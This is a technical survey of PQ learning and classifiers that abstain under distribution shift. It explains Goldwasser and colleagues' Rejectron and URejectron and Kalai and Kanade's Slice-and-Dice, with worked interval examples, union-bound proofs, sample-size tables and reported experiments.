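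Someone who knew P and Q could abstain on every x for which Q(x) is more than 1/ε times P(x). These points have total probability below ε under P. On all other points, Q(x) is at most P(x)/ε, so a rule with error ε² under P has error at most ε on those points under Q. A PAC learner can find such a rule with about d/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

A learner that has only samples usually cannot find this region. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even to tell whether P and Q are identical or do not overlap at all, the number of examples must be at least on the order of the square root of the number of possible inputs. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^100 possible inputs, so this would take at least on the order of 10^15 examples. Their learner therefore does not estimate the ratio Q(x)/P(x).

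### Covering several test distributions at once

The definition of PQ learning does not limit errors on P, and it covers only one test distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues remove both limitations by mixing the distributions. Suppose a platform wants one classifier for k kinds of private message, with distributions Q₁, …, Q_k. For each test example, the platform picks one of the k + 1 distributions P, Q₁, …, Q_k at random and draws an unlabelled example from it. It then runs the PQ learner with accuracy ε/(k + 1).

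The error rate on the blend is the average of the error rates on the k + 1 distributions. Multiplying the PQ guarantee by k + 1 therefore bounds the sum of the rejection rate on P, the error rate on P and the error rates on the k test distributions by ε. The number of examples that the 2020 learner needs grows as 1/ε², so blending multiplies it by about (k + 1)², which is 16 for three kinds of message.

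### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues named their learner Rejectron. It uses an ERM oracle for C and proceeds as follows.

1. Fit a rule h to the training data. In a realizable problem, h makes no training mistakes.
2. Consider the rules in C that agree with h on every training example. Among these, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test examples, leaving out test examples already rejected.
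3. If c disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test sample, reject every input on which c and h disagree, including inputs outside the sample. Then return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop. The classifier answers h(x) where h agrees with every c that caused a rejection, and abstains everywhere else.

An ERM oracle finds rules with few mistakes, but step 2 requires a rule with many disagreements, so Rejectron flips labels. It builds an artificial sample with n + 1 copies of each training example, labeled by h, and one copy of each remaining test example, given the opposite of h's label. On the test examples, a rule therefore makes fewer mistakes the more often it disagrees with h. Disagreeing with h on a single training example adds n + 1 mistakes, more than a rule could make on all the test examples combined, so the oracle always returns a rule that agrees with h on every training example.

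With a million examples of each kind, the artificial sample has about 10^12 entries. An oracle that accepts weighted examples needs only two million.

Each round before the last rejects more than a fraction ε of the test sample, and no example is rejected twice, so there are at most 1/ε rounds before the last.

The limit on errors holds because the target f is in C and fits the training data. Wherever the classifier answers wrongly, f disagrees with h. If the classifier were still wrong on more than a share ε of the test sample, f would disagree with h on more than that share, and step 2 would have found f or a rule with even more disagreements. So when Rejectron stops, it is wrong on at most a share ε of the test sample. This part of the proof involves no probability and holds for every training and test sample.

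Rivest and Sloan's 1988 classifier abstains wherever any two rules that fit the training data disagree. Rejectron ignores a disagreement unless it covers many test points. This loses the older classifier's guarantee of never erring, but it lets Rejectron learn classes on which the older classifier rejects nearly everything.

### Rejectron on the interval example

Let there be 1,000 training points from [0,5] and 1,000 test points from [0,10], and let ε be 2%.

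In case A every training label is 0. Suppose the oracle returns the always-0 rule as h. The rule that is 1 above the last training point also fits the training data, and it disagrees with h on about 500 test points. No other fitting rule disagrees on more, so Rejectron rejects (5,10]. In the next round, a fitting interval must lie in a gap between neighbouring training points. Each gap holds half a test point on average, far below the 20 needed for another rejection. Rejectron therefore stops with the classifier recommended in section 1, which predicts 0 up to 5 and abstains above.

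The result is the same whichever fitting rule the oracle returns. If h is 1 on [5.5,9], the fitting rule that differs most from h is 1 only on (9,10]. The two differ on all of [5.5,10], which is 45% of Q, and Rejectron rejects that interval. In the second round, the rule that is 1 on (5,5.5) differs from h on another 5% of Q, and Rejectron rejects that as well.

In case B the training labels include 1s, and any rule that fits them is an interval with its ends in the two small gaps around 2 and 3. Two such rules can differ only in those gaps, which hold about ten test points. This is fewer than 20, so Rejectron stops in the first round and rejects nothing. It predicts 0 on all of (5,10], although no training point lies there. It may be wrong in the gaps, on up to about 1% of Q.

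### Why the classifier rejects few points from P

Every rule that Rejectron uses agrees with h on the training data, so Rejectron never rejects a training example. The proof must also show that it seldom rejects fresh points from P. This does not follow immediately, because Rejectron chooses the region where it abstains after seeing both samples, and the choice depends on Q. The proof therefore uses a union bound over every region that Rejectron could return.

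The region depends only on h and the rules c₁ to c_T from the T rounds that reject something. By Sauer's lemma, the limit on labellings from section 1, T + 1 rules can together label the n training points and n fresh points from P in at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) ways. These labels determine which of the 2n points the classifier rejects.

Suppose one of these patterns rejects s points. Training points and fresh points have the same distribution, so we can treat all 2n points as drawn together and then split at random into two halves. The pattern causes trouble only if all s rejected points land in the fresh half. The first lands there with probability 1/2. Given that it does, the second lands there with probability (n − 1)/(2n − 1), which is slightly less than 1/2, and the probability keeps falling for each later point. The probability that all s land in the fresh half is therefore at most 2^(−s).

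By the union bound, the probability that any pattern rejects no training points and at least a share ξ of the fresh points is at most

(2n)^(d(T+1)) · 2^(−ξn).

This equals δ when ξ = (d(T + 1)·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n. Since T + 1 is at most 2/ε, the share of fresh points rejected is at most about 2d·log₂(2n)/(εn). A smaller ε lowers the limit on errors but allows more rounds, which raises the limit on rejections. The two limits are about equal when ε is on the order of √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

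With d = 10, a million examples of each kind and ε = 2.05%, at most 48 rounds reject anything. Tuples of 49 rules produce at most about 10^3,087 patterns. Each pattern that rejects 2.05% of the fresh points has a probability below 10^(−6,160) of rejecting no training points, so the probability that any of them does so is at most about 10^(−3,073).

By a similar union bound, a classifier that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the test sample is very probably wrong on at most a fraction 2ε of Q. This bound covers only c₁ to c_T, because h and f do not depend on the test sample.

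### How many examples the guarantee takes

Goldwasser and colleagues combine the two limits by giving each a failure probability of δ/2. Their main theorem sets

ε* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n

and states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron's rejection rate on P is at most ε* and its error rate on Q is at most 2ε*. The table evaluates this for d = 10 and δ = 0.05. The last column gives the error limit that the same kind of counting argument yields for a rule that fits the training data when the test points also come from P.

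| Examples of each kind | Rejection rate on P at most | Error rate on Q at most | Error with no shift at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28.6% | 57.2% | 3.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.9% | 19.9% | 0.36% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4% | 6.8% | 0.043% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.39% | 0.78% | 0.0006% |

A million labelled examples is a lot for a class with d = 10, such as halfspaces in nine dimensions. For halfspaces in 1,000 dimensions, the same number of examples gives much weaker limits of about 34% and 68%. If the total variation distance is one half, the classifier with limits of 3.4% and 6.8% may answer on as little as 47% of Q, and up to 15% of its answers may be wrong.

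These are worst-case limits, and the classifier can do much better. In the interval example with 1,000 points of each kind, the theorem's limits are about 40% and 79%, but the classifier in case A rejects almost nothing from P and makes almost no errors.

A user can also choose ε to suit the application. With d = 10 and a million examples, setting ε to 10% raises the limit on the error rate to 20% and lowers the limit on the rejection rate to about 0.8%.

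### The square root is unavoidable

Without shift, error falls in proportion to d/n, up to logarithmic factors. Rejectron's limits fall only as √(d/n), so halving them takes about four times as many examples. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no PQ learner can do better in general.

In the paper's example, the inputs are whole numbers, and each rule in C is 1 on exactly d of them. P is uniform on 1 to 8n, and Q is uniform on 1 to k, where k = √(8dn). The target is 1 on d numbers chosen at random from the first k. With d = 10 and n = 1,000,000, P covers eight million numbers and Q covers only the first 8,944.

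The training sample contains each number with probability at most 1/8. With probability at least 1/2, the sample misses at least half of the first k numbers and at least half of the 1s. The learner cannot tell the unseen numbers apart, and it has three choices.

- Rejecting them costs at least (k/2)/(8n) in rejections on P.
- Answering 0 costs at least (d/2)/k in errors on Q.
- Answering 1 costs more, because most of them have label 0.

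The first two amounts both equal √(d/(32n)), so the two rates add up to at least half of that on average. Unlabelled examples do not help, since the learner would face the same choice even if it knew Q exactly.

The upper and lower limits grow at the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor, but differ greatly in size. For d = 10 and a million examples, the lower limit on the sum of the two rates is 0.028%, while Rejectron guarantees a sum of at most about 10%.

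The square root comes from counting rejections on P. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021; OOD means "out of distribution") avoids it by counting only errors and abstentions on test points. A wrong answer adds 1 to the loss and an abstention adds a fixed amount α, as in Chow's rule. The learner fits a rule h, then chooses how to abstain on the test points so that the highest possible loss, over all target rules that fit the training data, is as low as possible. The calculation uses only the two samples, so the learner does not need to know P, Q or f.

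The expected cost per test point is at most α times the total variation distance, plus 2d·log₂(3n)/n. With d = 10, a million examples, α = 0.1 and a distance of one half, this is 5.04%, compared with 12.2% from Rejectron's limits for the same data. In the example with whole numbers, P and Q hardly overlap, so Kalai and Kanade's bound allows the classifier to abstain on almost all of Q. Their method also recovers a PQ guarantee with the square-root rate when run on a test sample that consists mostly of points from P.

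### An adversary who knows the classifier

Test points may come from someone who wants the classifier to fail. A spammer who finds one image that h misclassifies can send it thousands of times. A classifier that fixes its region of abstention before seeing the test points will misclassify every copy if the image lies outside that region.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for this setting. The learner fits h to n labelled examples from P. A true test set of n points is then drawn from P. An adversary knows the training data, the true test set, f, h and the learner's code, and can replace any number of the test points with arbitrary inputs. The function f still determines the correct labels of these inputs. Rejectron chooses where to abstain after the adversary has made the replacements.

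With probability at least 1 − δ, for every test set that the adversary could submit, the classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of it and would reject at most a share ε of the true test set, where

ε = √(2d·log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n.

For d = 10, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 2.05%. If the adversary replaces 20% of the test points, rejected unaltered points make up at most 2.05% of the test set, so the classifier rejects at most about 22% in total. The earlier proof needs little change because the limit on errors in the sample holds for every test set, and the union bound already covers every region the adversary could cause.

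A NeurIPS referee for the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues objected that a realistic adversary would know where the classifier abstains and choose test points elsewhere. The theorem partly addresses this objection. Rejectron is deterministic, so the adversary can work out in advance where the classifier would abstain for each test set, and the guarantee still holds. But the guarantee covers only the test set on which Rejectron ran. An adversary who acts after the learner has fixed the abstention region could send only points that the classifier answers wrongly, so the learner has to rerun Rejectron on each new batch.

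Against such an adversary, a learner also needs on the order of d/ε² examples in both the training set and each test batch. When the test points are drawn at random from Q, the lower bound applies only to training examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether far fewer test examples would be enough.

### Choosing where to abstain without labels

A second algorithm, URejectron, chooses where to abstain using only unlabelled training and test points. In each round it looks for two rules in C that agree on all training points but disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test sample, and it rejects every input on which they disagree. Its limits on errors and rejections are the same as Rejectron's in the adversarial setting, and they hold for all targets in C at once.

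Because URejectron doesn't use labels, a user can combine it with a classifier that someone else trained, including one with more than two labels. But it needs an ERM oracle for a larger class, which consists of the regions where two rules in C disagree. It can also reject points unnecessarily. In case B, the always-0 rule and the rule that is 1 on (5,10] agree on every training input, so URejectron rejects all of (5,10]. Rejectron classifies points there because both rules are inconsistent with the training labels.

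It would be simpler to train a single rule from C to tell training points from test points and reject whatever it assigns to the test side, but this can fail if C contains only halfspaces. The test points may form a dense cluster in the middle of the training data, which no flat boundary can separate from the points around it. Two halfspaces with slightly different boundaries can still disagree on the cluster while agreeing on the training points, so URejectron can find the cluster.

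### Experiments on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the approach on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters. They trained the classifier on 7,000 images of each of eight lower-case letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t), or 56,000 in all. They then built two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was more lower-case letters. In the "natural" set, the other half was capitals of the same eight letters. For the other half of the "adversarial" set, they took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing a single pixel slightly in each copy.

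The experiments used only the simplest form of URejectron, with one round. A model learned to tell training images from test images, and the system rejected every image that scored beyond a threshold. The experiments covered a random forest, which misread 3.6% of ordinary lower-case letters, and a small neural network, which misread 1.3%. On both test sets, a suitable threshold gave few rejections on P and few errors on the test images that the system did not reject.

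For comparison, they trained SelectiveNet, then a leading neural network for selective classification, which learns when to abstain from training data alone.

| SelectiveNet tested on | Rejection rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-case letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Natural set, half capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Adversarial set | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet did well on the natural set, where it rejected about 71% of the capitals, assuming it treated the lower-case half as usual. It failed on the adversarial set, as would any method that ignores the test points and accepts the copied images. But the error rate of 76.78% is hard to reconcile with the design. Half of the set is ordinary letters, on which SelectiveNet almost never errs. After it rejects 24% of the set, the copied images can make up at most 66% of the images it classifies, so the error rate probably refers to a different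 mix.

The experiment was a proof of concept and tested little of the theory. The NeurIPS referee quoted above thought the full algorithms should have to beat a baseline model that separates training from test images. The referee also called the adversarial set easy, because thousands of near-identical images are simple to spot. Goldwasser and colleagues left evaluating the full algorithms to later work, and the referee did not raise the paper's score.

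Later tests with deep networks and small changes to images were less favourable. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021) found that URejectron caught images altered by one attack but missed those altered by another, and that it rejected images with harmless changes in brightness. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also describes its performance in practical deep learning as low under strong attacks. These results do not contradict the theorems, which require an exact ERM oracle and, for a class as large as a deep network's, far more data than would be available, but they show that the guarantees do not carry over to such networks by default.

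### When no rule fits both sources exactly

The guarantee fails if the labelling rule changes between training and testing. Goldwasser and colleagues also study a milder problem, in which some rule in C errs on a small share η of each source. In ordinary agnostic learning, a learner could get its error close to η, but in PQ learning the sum of the two rates has a lower bound of order √η, however much data the learner has.

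An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose ten rare inputs have probability 1% each under P and 10% each under Q, one common input has the other 90% under P, and every training label is 0. The class C contains the rules that output 1 on exactly one input. The rule that matches the test labels outputs 1 on one of the ten rare inputs, so its error under P is only 1%. The training data can't be used to determine which of the ten it is.

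Rejecting all ten inputs gives a 10% rejection rate on P, and answering 0 on all ten gives a 10% error rate on Q. If the learner rejects some and answers 0 on the rest, the two rates still add up to 10% on average. Some rule has only 1% error on P and none on Q, but no learner can bring the total below 10%, which is ten times that rule's error on P.

Rejectron can handle this setting if the user knows η. It gives each disagreement between c and h a weight of Λ on a training example and 1 on a test example, rather than requiring c to agree with h on every training example. Rejectron then rejects at most a fraction 1/Λ of the training sample, so a large Λ makes rejections on P rare. But a large Λ also prevents Rejectron from using the best rule, which disagrees with some training labels, and this can add errors of about 2Λη. Setting Λ near 1/√η balances these effects and makes the error and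 rejection rates both of order √η.

The theorem's constants are large. With η = 1% and unlimited data, it allows an error rate of 30% and a rejection rate of 57%. Later definitions of PQ learning, such as the one in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024), let the limits depend on how well a single rule can fit both sources. Chandrasekaran and colleagues achieve considerably tighter limits for training distributions of a known and suitable kind. If the best rule errs on 1% of each source and the user permits 14% rejections on P, the error rate on Q is at most about 15%, plus a term that shrinks with more data.

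Random mistakes in the training labels are less of a problem. Suppose each label is wrong with some probability below one half, independently of the others. The learner can then fit a rule to a large extra sample and use it to correct the labels of the n examples it gives Rejectron. With high probability all n corrected labels are right, and the original guarantee applies. But the extra sample must have on the order of d·n²/δ² examples. For d = 10, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, that is more than 10^15, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

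### Unlabelled test data and unequal refusals

The NeurIPS referee also doubted that the setting arises in practice. Developers would have to know that their training data are unrepresentative, collect examples from the real source, and then leave them unlabeled. Goldwasser and colleagues name plausible cases, such as the private messages mentioned in section 1 and systems that process their inputs in batches. A platform that must classify images immediately could still run the algorithm every evening and have people inspect the images it rejects, but this protection would come after the initial classifications had gone out.

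When developers can label data from the new source, doing so is often better than abstaining. Commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph have been very inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training images showed mostly light-skinned ones. Goldwasser and colleagues write that developers in such a case should collect more varied training data, even at greater expense, or not use machine learning at all, rather than use PQ learning.

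The definition offers little protection here. A classifier with a 3.4% rejection rate on P could still reject every member of a group that makes up 3.4% of the training data, and there is no limit on rejections for a group absent from the training data. Abstention can spare such people a wrong answer, but it can also deny them a service that everyone else receives. Kalai and Kanade also warn that passing rejected cases to a human reviewer may reveal the identity of people who would prefer to stay anonymous.

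Rejectron also runs fast only if its ERM oracle does, and exact ERM is NP-hard for many simple classes, such as disjunctions. In 2021, Kalai and Kanade introduced Slice-and-Dice, an algorithm that replaces the oracle with one-sided learners of the kind described in the previous section.

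## 2021, abstaining with the help of one-sided learners

Rejectron needs an ERM oracle because its artificial sample gives every test point the opposite of the label that the fitted rule h predicts. Many of the resulting 1s should be 0s and many of the 0s should be 1s, so the oracle has to handle both kinds of wrong label at once.

Kalai and Kanade split the inputs according to the fitted rule's answer. Where the rule answers 0, the only wrong labels are 1s that should be 0s. A positive reliable learner can handle these, because it only has to match the best rule in C that has no false positives. Where the rule answers 1, a negative reliable learner does the same with the labels exchanged. They call the split "slicing" and the repeated rejections within each part "dicing".

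### The algorithm

The user chooses ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a classifier whose error rate on Q and rejection rate on P are both at most ε. We write ε₀ for ε/4.

1. Fit a rule c to the training data, with error at most ε/4 on P.
2. Take the part of the inputs where c outputs 0. If this part has probability less than ε₀ under P, reject all of it and go to step 7.
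3. If the inputs in this part that are not yet rejected have probability at most ε₀ under Q, go to step 7.
4. Build an artificial sample. Half of it consists of training points from this part with their true labels. The other half consists of test points from this part that are not yet rejected, all with label 1.
5. Run a positive reliable learner on the sample to get a rule g. If g outputs 1 on less than a share ε₀/2 of the remaining test points in this part, discard g and go to step 7.
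6. Otherwise, reject every input in this part on which g outputs 1, and return to step 3.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 on the part where c outputs 1, using a negative reliable learner. The test points now carry label 0, and the algorithm rejects inputs on which g outputs 0.
8. Answer c(x) on every input that neither part rejected, and abstain on the rest.

Step 1 needs no extra tool. The training labels contain no noise, so the best rule in C makes no mistakes of either kind, and a one-sided learner with accuracy ε/8 returns a rule with error at most ε/4.

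The stopping rules in steps 2 and 3 apply when a part is too rare to matter. Rejecting a part that is rare under P adds few rejections, and answering on a part that is rare under Q can add only a few errors. The rules also limit the running time, because the algorithm gets a point from a part by drawing points until one lands there. This takes at most about 1/ε₀ draws on average if the part has probability at least ε₀.

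The stopping rule in step 5 relies on the target f. On the artificial sample, f has no false positives, because the training points are labeled by f and the test points are all labeled 1. The learner must therefore output 1 on nearly as many test points as f does. If it outputs 1 on very few, f must be 0 on most of the remaining test points, so c correctly outputs 0 there.

With ε = 8%, the thresholds in steps 2 and 3 are 2% and the one in step 5 is 1%. Each rejection removes at least 1% of the test points that remain in the part, so at most 391 rounds can reject anything before step 3 ends the loop. The learner in each round must be accurate to about 0.0026%. Rejectron with a threshold of 2% needs at most 50 such rounds, but each requires the stronger oracle.

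Kalai and Kanade state the algorithm with exact probabilities in steps 2, 3 and 5. A real program would estimate them from samples, which changes only constant factors.

The true labels in step 4 matter because c may be slightly wrong. Suppose f is 1 on [2,3] and c is 1 only on [2.1,3]. The training points in [2,2.1) then fall in the part where c outputs 0, although their true label is 1. If the algorithm relabelled them as 0, f would have false positives on the sample, so the learner would no longer have to match f and the argument for step 5 would fail.

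### Why the algorithm needs to slice

In the simpler plan from Section 3, one rule from C separates test points from training points, and the classifier rejects everything on the test side. Kalai and Kanade show that this plan can fail with only four points.

The four points lie at north, east, south and west on a circle. Each rule in C draws a straight line through the centre and outputs 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Training inputs are equally likely to be east or west, and test inputs are equally likely to be any of the four points. If east has label 1 and west has label 0, the line can still tilt either way, so north could be 1 and south 0, or the reverse. A classifier that answers on both north and south is either right on both or wrong on both, and if it is wrong, its error rate on Q is 50%. It should therefore reject north and south and answer on east and west.

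No single rule in C can separate north from the training points. Every line through the centre puts opposite points on opposite sides, so the test side of any rule contains east or west, which is half of P. Adding the two constant rules does not help, since one rejects nothing and the other rejects everything.

Now suppose the algorithm first slices the points by the output of c, which is 1 on north and east and 0 on south and west. The part where c outputs 0 contains one training point, west, with label 0, and two test points, south and west, which the algorithm labels 1. A line through the centre can separate south from west, so the positive reliable learner finds a rule that outputs 1 on south and 0 on west. That rule also outputs 1 on east, but this doesn't matter because east lies in the other part. The algorithm rejects south. Only west remains in the next round, and the loop stops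 because the learner cannot output 1 there without many false positives. In the other part, the algorithm rejects north in the same way. The final classifier answers correctly on east and west and abstains on north and south.

### The algorithm on the interval example

Take the interval example again, with P uniform on [0,5], Q uniform on [0,10] and ε = 8%.

In case A, f is 1 only on [7,8] and every training label is 0. Suppose c outputs 0 on the whole line. Half of the artificial sample lies on [0,5] with label 0, a quarter lies on [0,5] with label 1, and a quarter lies on (5,10] with label 1. The best rule without false positives outputs 1 exactly on (5,10]. The learner must output 1 on nearly all of that interval and almost nowhere else, so the algorithm rejects (5,10].

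In the second round, the remaining test points are uniform on [0,5], like the training points. If g outputs 1 on a share s of them, its false positive rate is s/2, which can be at most 0.0026%. So s is far below the 1% that step 5 requires, and the loop stops. The part where c outputs 1 is empty. The final classifier outputs 0 on points up to 5 and abstains above that, as Rejectron's does.

The choice of c makes no difference here. If c were 1 on [5.5,9], the part where c outputs 1 would have probability 0 under P, so step 2 would reject all of it. The first round on the other part would remove (5,5.5) and (9,10], because the single interval (5,10] covers both.

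In case B, f is 1 only on [2,3], and c is an interval very close to that, so c outputs 0 on [0,2) and (3,10]. The training points in this region lie below 5 and have label 0. The test points there have label 1, and five ninths of them lie above 5. The interval (5,10] again belongs to C and has no false positives on this sample, so the learner must again output 1 on nearly all of it. The algorithm rejects (5,10], which is half of Q.

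These rejections are unnecessary, because the 1s on [2,3] in the training data are enough to show that the answer above 5 is 0. But slicing puts those points in the other part, so the artificial sample does not contain them, and an interval above 5 is consistent with the points that remain. Kalai and Kanade count it as an advantage that the learner need not also classify the true 1s correctly, but in case B this makes the classifier withhold half of its answers on Q.

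### Same guarantee, different refusals

In case B, Rejectron rejects nothing from Q and Slice-and-Dice rejects half. Both satisfy the definition of PQ learning, because it limits rejections on Q only through the rejection rate on P and the total variation distance between P and Q, which is one half here.

The table also includes two methods from section 3: URejectron and the method from the second 2021 paper by Kalai and Kanade, which minimizes the highest possible loss. The table uses a loss of 0.1 for each abstention and 1 for each error.

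| Method | Learner it needs | Share of Q rejected in case A | Share of Q rejected in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejectron | ERM oracle for C | about 50% | 0% |
| URejectron | ERM oracle for disagreements between rules in C | about 50% | about 50% |
| Slice-and-Dice | One-sided learners for C | about 50% | about 50% |
| Lowest worst-case loss | ERM oracle for C | about 50% | at most about 1% |

The last method penalizes every abstention on a test point. In case B, all the rules that fit agree above 5, so answering there adds nothing to the worst-case loss, while always abstaining there would add 0.05 to the average penalty. The method abstains only in the small gaps around 2 and 3, if at all.

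A user who can run more than one of these algorithms should therefore compare how often each one abstains on the test data.

A different artificial sample would avoid the extra rejections in Case B, even with the weaker learner. Suppose all the training points, including those in [2,3], make up 90% of the sample, and the remaining 10% are test points on which c outputs 0. The interval (5,10] then has false negatives on the training points in [2,3], which are 18% of the sample, and on the test points below 5, which are another 4.4%. The interval [2,3] has false negatives only on the test points, which are 10%. A learner that returns the best interval would therefore return [2,3] or something very close, and the algorithm would reject nothing above 5. The target f still has no false positives on this sample, so the reasoning behind step 5 still applies, but the learner has to be more accurate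 because the test points carry less weight. Kalai and Kanade do not discuss this variant.

### Getting a one-sided learner in practice

Kalai and Kanade write that Slice-and-Dice would be easy to implement with off-the-shelf classifiers. They suggest several ways to turn an ordinary classifier into a positive reliable learner:

- give the examples with label 0 a much higher weight
- discard most of the examples with label 1 at random
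- use a training method that accepts different costs for different errors, and set a high cost for false positives
- train as usual, but output 1 only where the classifier is most confident.

All but the last give false positives more weight than false negatives during training. For its proof, the reduction in section 2 needs the weight of a false negative to be half the learner's accuracy parameter times the weight of a false positive. With ε = 8%, Slice-and-Dice needs an accuracy parameter of about 0.0026%, so each 0 would have to count about 78,000 times as much as each 1. A practical version would use much milder weights and far fewer rounds, and the theorem would no longer cover it.

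Confidence thresholds can give a firmer guarantee on one side. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, set out a standard method from 2018 called the umbrella algorithm. It sets aside n examples with label 0, scores them with the trained classifier, and uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold. The probability that more than a share α of all inputs with label 0 score above this threshold is at most

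Σ (from j = k to n) C(n,j)·(1 − α)^j·α^(n−j),

where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n examples. The user picks the smallest k for which this sum is at most the permitted failure probability. Even the highest threshold, k = n, leaves a failure probability of (1 − α)^n, so the method needs a minimum number of examples. With both α and the failure probability at 10%, it needs 22.

In Slice-and-Dice, the examples with label 0 would be training points on which c correctly outputs 0. Suppose a user allows ten rounds and wants to reject at most 2% of such points in total, with 95% confidence. By the union bound, allowing 0.2% per round with a failure probability of 0.5% is enough. Each round then needs at least 2,647 fresh training points to set the threshold.

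This limit on rejections holds even when the scores are poor, but the limit on errors can fail. If the scores don't separate the test points that f labels 1 from the training points, few test points pass the threshold. The loop then stops early, and the classifier answers 0 on all the test points that f labels 1. A positive reliable learner must also have nearly as few false negatives as the best safe rule in C, and a threshold alone cannot ensure that.

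*Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, NeurIPS 2025) gives conditions under which thresholding does ensure it. The predictor, which outputs a probability for each input, must be calibrated and "multiaccurate". Calibrated means that among inputs to which it gives probability p, about a share p have label 1. Multiaccurate means that for every rule in C, its probabilities are right on average over the inputs where the rule outputs 1. If a rule in C has no false positives, all inputs where it outputs 1 have label 1, so the predictor's average there must be close to 1, and nearly all of these inputs pass a high threshold. Calibration ensures that few inputs with label 0 pass it. But building such a predictor requires a form of agnostic learning, the kind of tool Slice-and-Dice was meant to avoid.

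The learner must also work on the artificial sample, which mixes points from P and Q and keeps only those in one part. A one-sided learner designed for Gaussian inputs is therefore not enough, even if P is Gaussian. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) gives an efficient one-sided learner for Gaussian inputs and proves that PQ learning with Gaussian training data can be much harder, at least for algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages.

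### Tests of the approach

Deep networks can learn one-sided rules well when training and test data come from the same distribution. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama, 2020) trained a network to find the largest region with few false positives for each class of image. The training objective rewards confidence in a class on images that belong to it and penalizes that confidence on all other images, with penalty weights that adjust during training. The classifier answers with the highest-scoring class if that class's score passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

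The experiments compared the one-sided method with three others on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), SVHN (house numbers) and a set of cat and dog pictures. An ordinary network that always answers was wrong on 9.58%, 3.86% and 5.72% of these images, respectively. With a target error of 0.5%, the one-sided method answered on over 4% more of the CIFAR-10 and cat and dog images than its competitors, with a smaller gain on SVHN. When the classifier had to answer on every image, an ordinary network did best.

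Such a network would have a harder task in Slice-and-Dice. The labels in these image sets are mostly right, while nine tenths of the 1s in the artificial sample for case A are wrong, since f is 1 only on [7,8]. The learner has to ignore the 1s below 5, where there are also 0s, and still output 1 above 5.

Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, set two thresholds on one score and abstain when the score falls between them. Their method limits the error rate for each true class, counting only the inputs that the classifier answers. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, they set both limits to 25%. A classifier that always answered had one error rate below this limit and the other well above it. With abstention, both were typically below it. The guarantee allows class proportions to change between training and test data, but the distribution of inputs within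 each class must stay the same. This condition fails in case B, where inputs with label 0 lie below 5 in the training data but extend to 10 in the test data.

Kalai and Kanade report no experiments with Slice-and-Dice, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published an implementation or a test of it. The nearest evidence is the experiment on handwritten letters by Goldwasser and colleagues, which resembles one round of dicing without slicing. The method worked on those images, but the model was a random forest or a neural network, whose boundaries can be far more complicated than a straight line. The experiment therefore does not show how much slicing would help on real data, or how many test images the full algorithm would reject unnecessarily.

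## How the union bounds add up in the 2021 proof

Without tests on real data, the case for Slice-and-Dice rests on Kalai and Kanade's proof that any class C with one-sided learners of both kinds is PQ-learnable. They have to bound how much of P the algorithm rejects, how much of Q it answers wrongly, and the probability that any of its many calls to a learner fails.

The algorithm runs one loop on the inputs where the fitted rule c outputs 0 and another on those where c outputs 1. The two halves of the proof are symmetric, so following the first is enough. Each half has an accuracy parameter ε₀ and a failure probability δ₀, which the full algorithm sets to ε/4 and δ/4. For example, if a user wants both rates to be at most 20% with 95% confidence, ε₀ is 5% and δ₀ is 1.25%.

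### What one half guarantees

The core of the proof is a lemma about the half where c outputs 0. With probability at least 1 − δ₀, both of the following hold:

- The half rejects at most a share ε₀ of P, plus the points from P on which c outputs 0 although the true label is 1.
- The points on which the classifier answers 0 although the true label is 1 make up at most a share ε₀ of Q.

The lemma holds for every P and Q and for any rule c. A worse c can cause more rejections on P, through the extra term in the first limit, but the limit on errors stays the same.

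If the part has probability below ε₀ under P, the algorithm rejects all of it, and both limits hold. Otherwise the algorithm enters the loop, and the proof requires counting the rounds.

### Counting the rounds

The loop runs only while the test points that remain in the part have probability above ε₀ under Q. In each round that rejects anything, the learner's rule g outputs 1 on at least a share ε₀/2 of these points, so at most a share 1 − ε₀/2 of them is left. After j rounds, the remaining probability is at most

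(1 − ε₀/2)^j ≤ e^(−jε₀/2).

The right-hand side falls to ε₀ when j reaches

M = (2/ε₀)·ln(1/ε₀),

so the half calls the learner at most M times, with M rounded up to a whole number. For ε₀ = 5%, each round removes at least 2.5% of the remaining test points, and M is 120.

This count holds even if the learner fails, because the algorithm checks how much g would remove before it rejects anything. The accuracy and failure probability of each call depend on M, so the proof would be circular if M also depended on the calls succeeding.

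### Adding up the rejections from P

Each call runs with accuracy ε₀/(2M), so the false positive rate of g on the artificial sample is at most ε₀/(2M). The test points in that sample all carry label 1 and cannot be false positives. Every false positive is therefore a training point with true label 0, and training points make up only half of the sample. It follows that g outputs 1 on at most a share ε₀/M of the training points in the part that have true label 0:

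½ · Pr[g(x) = 1 and f(x) = 0, for x from P in this part] ≤ ε₀/(2M).

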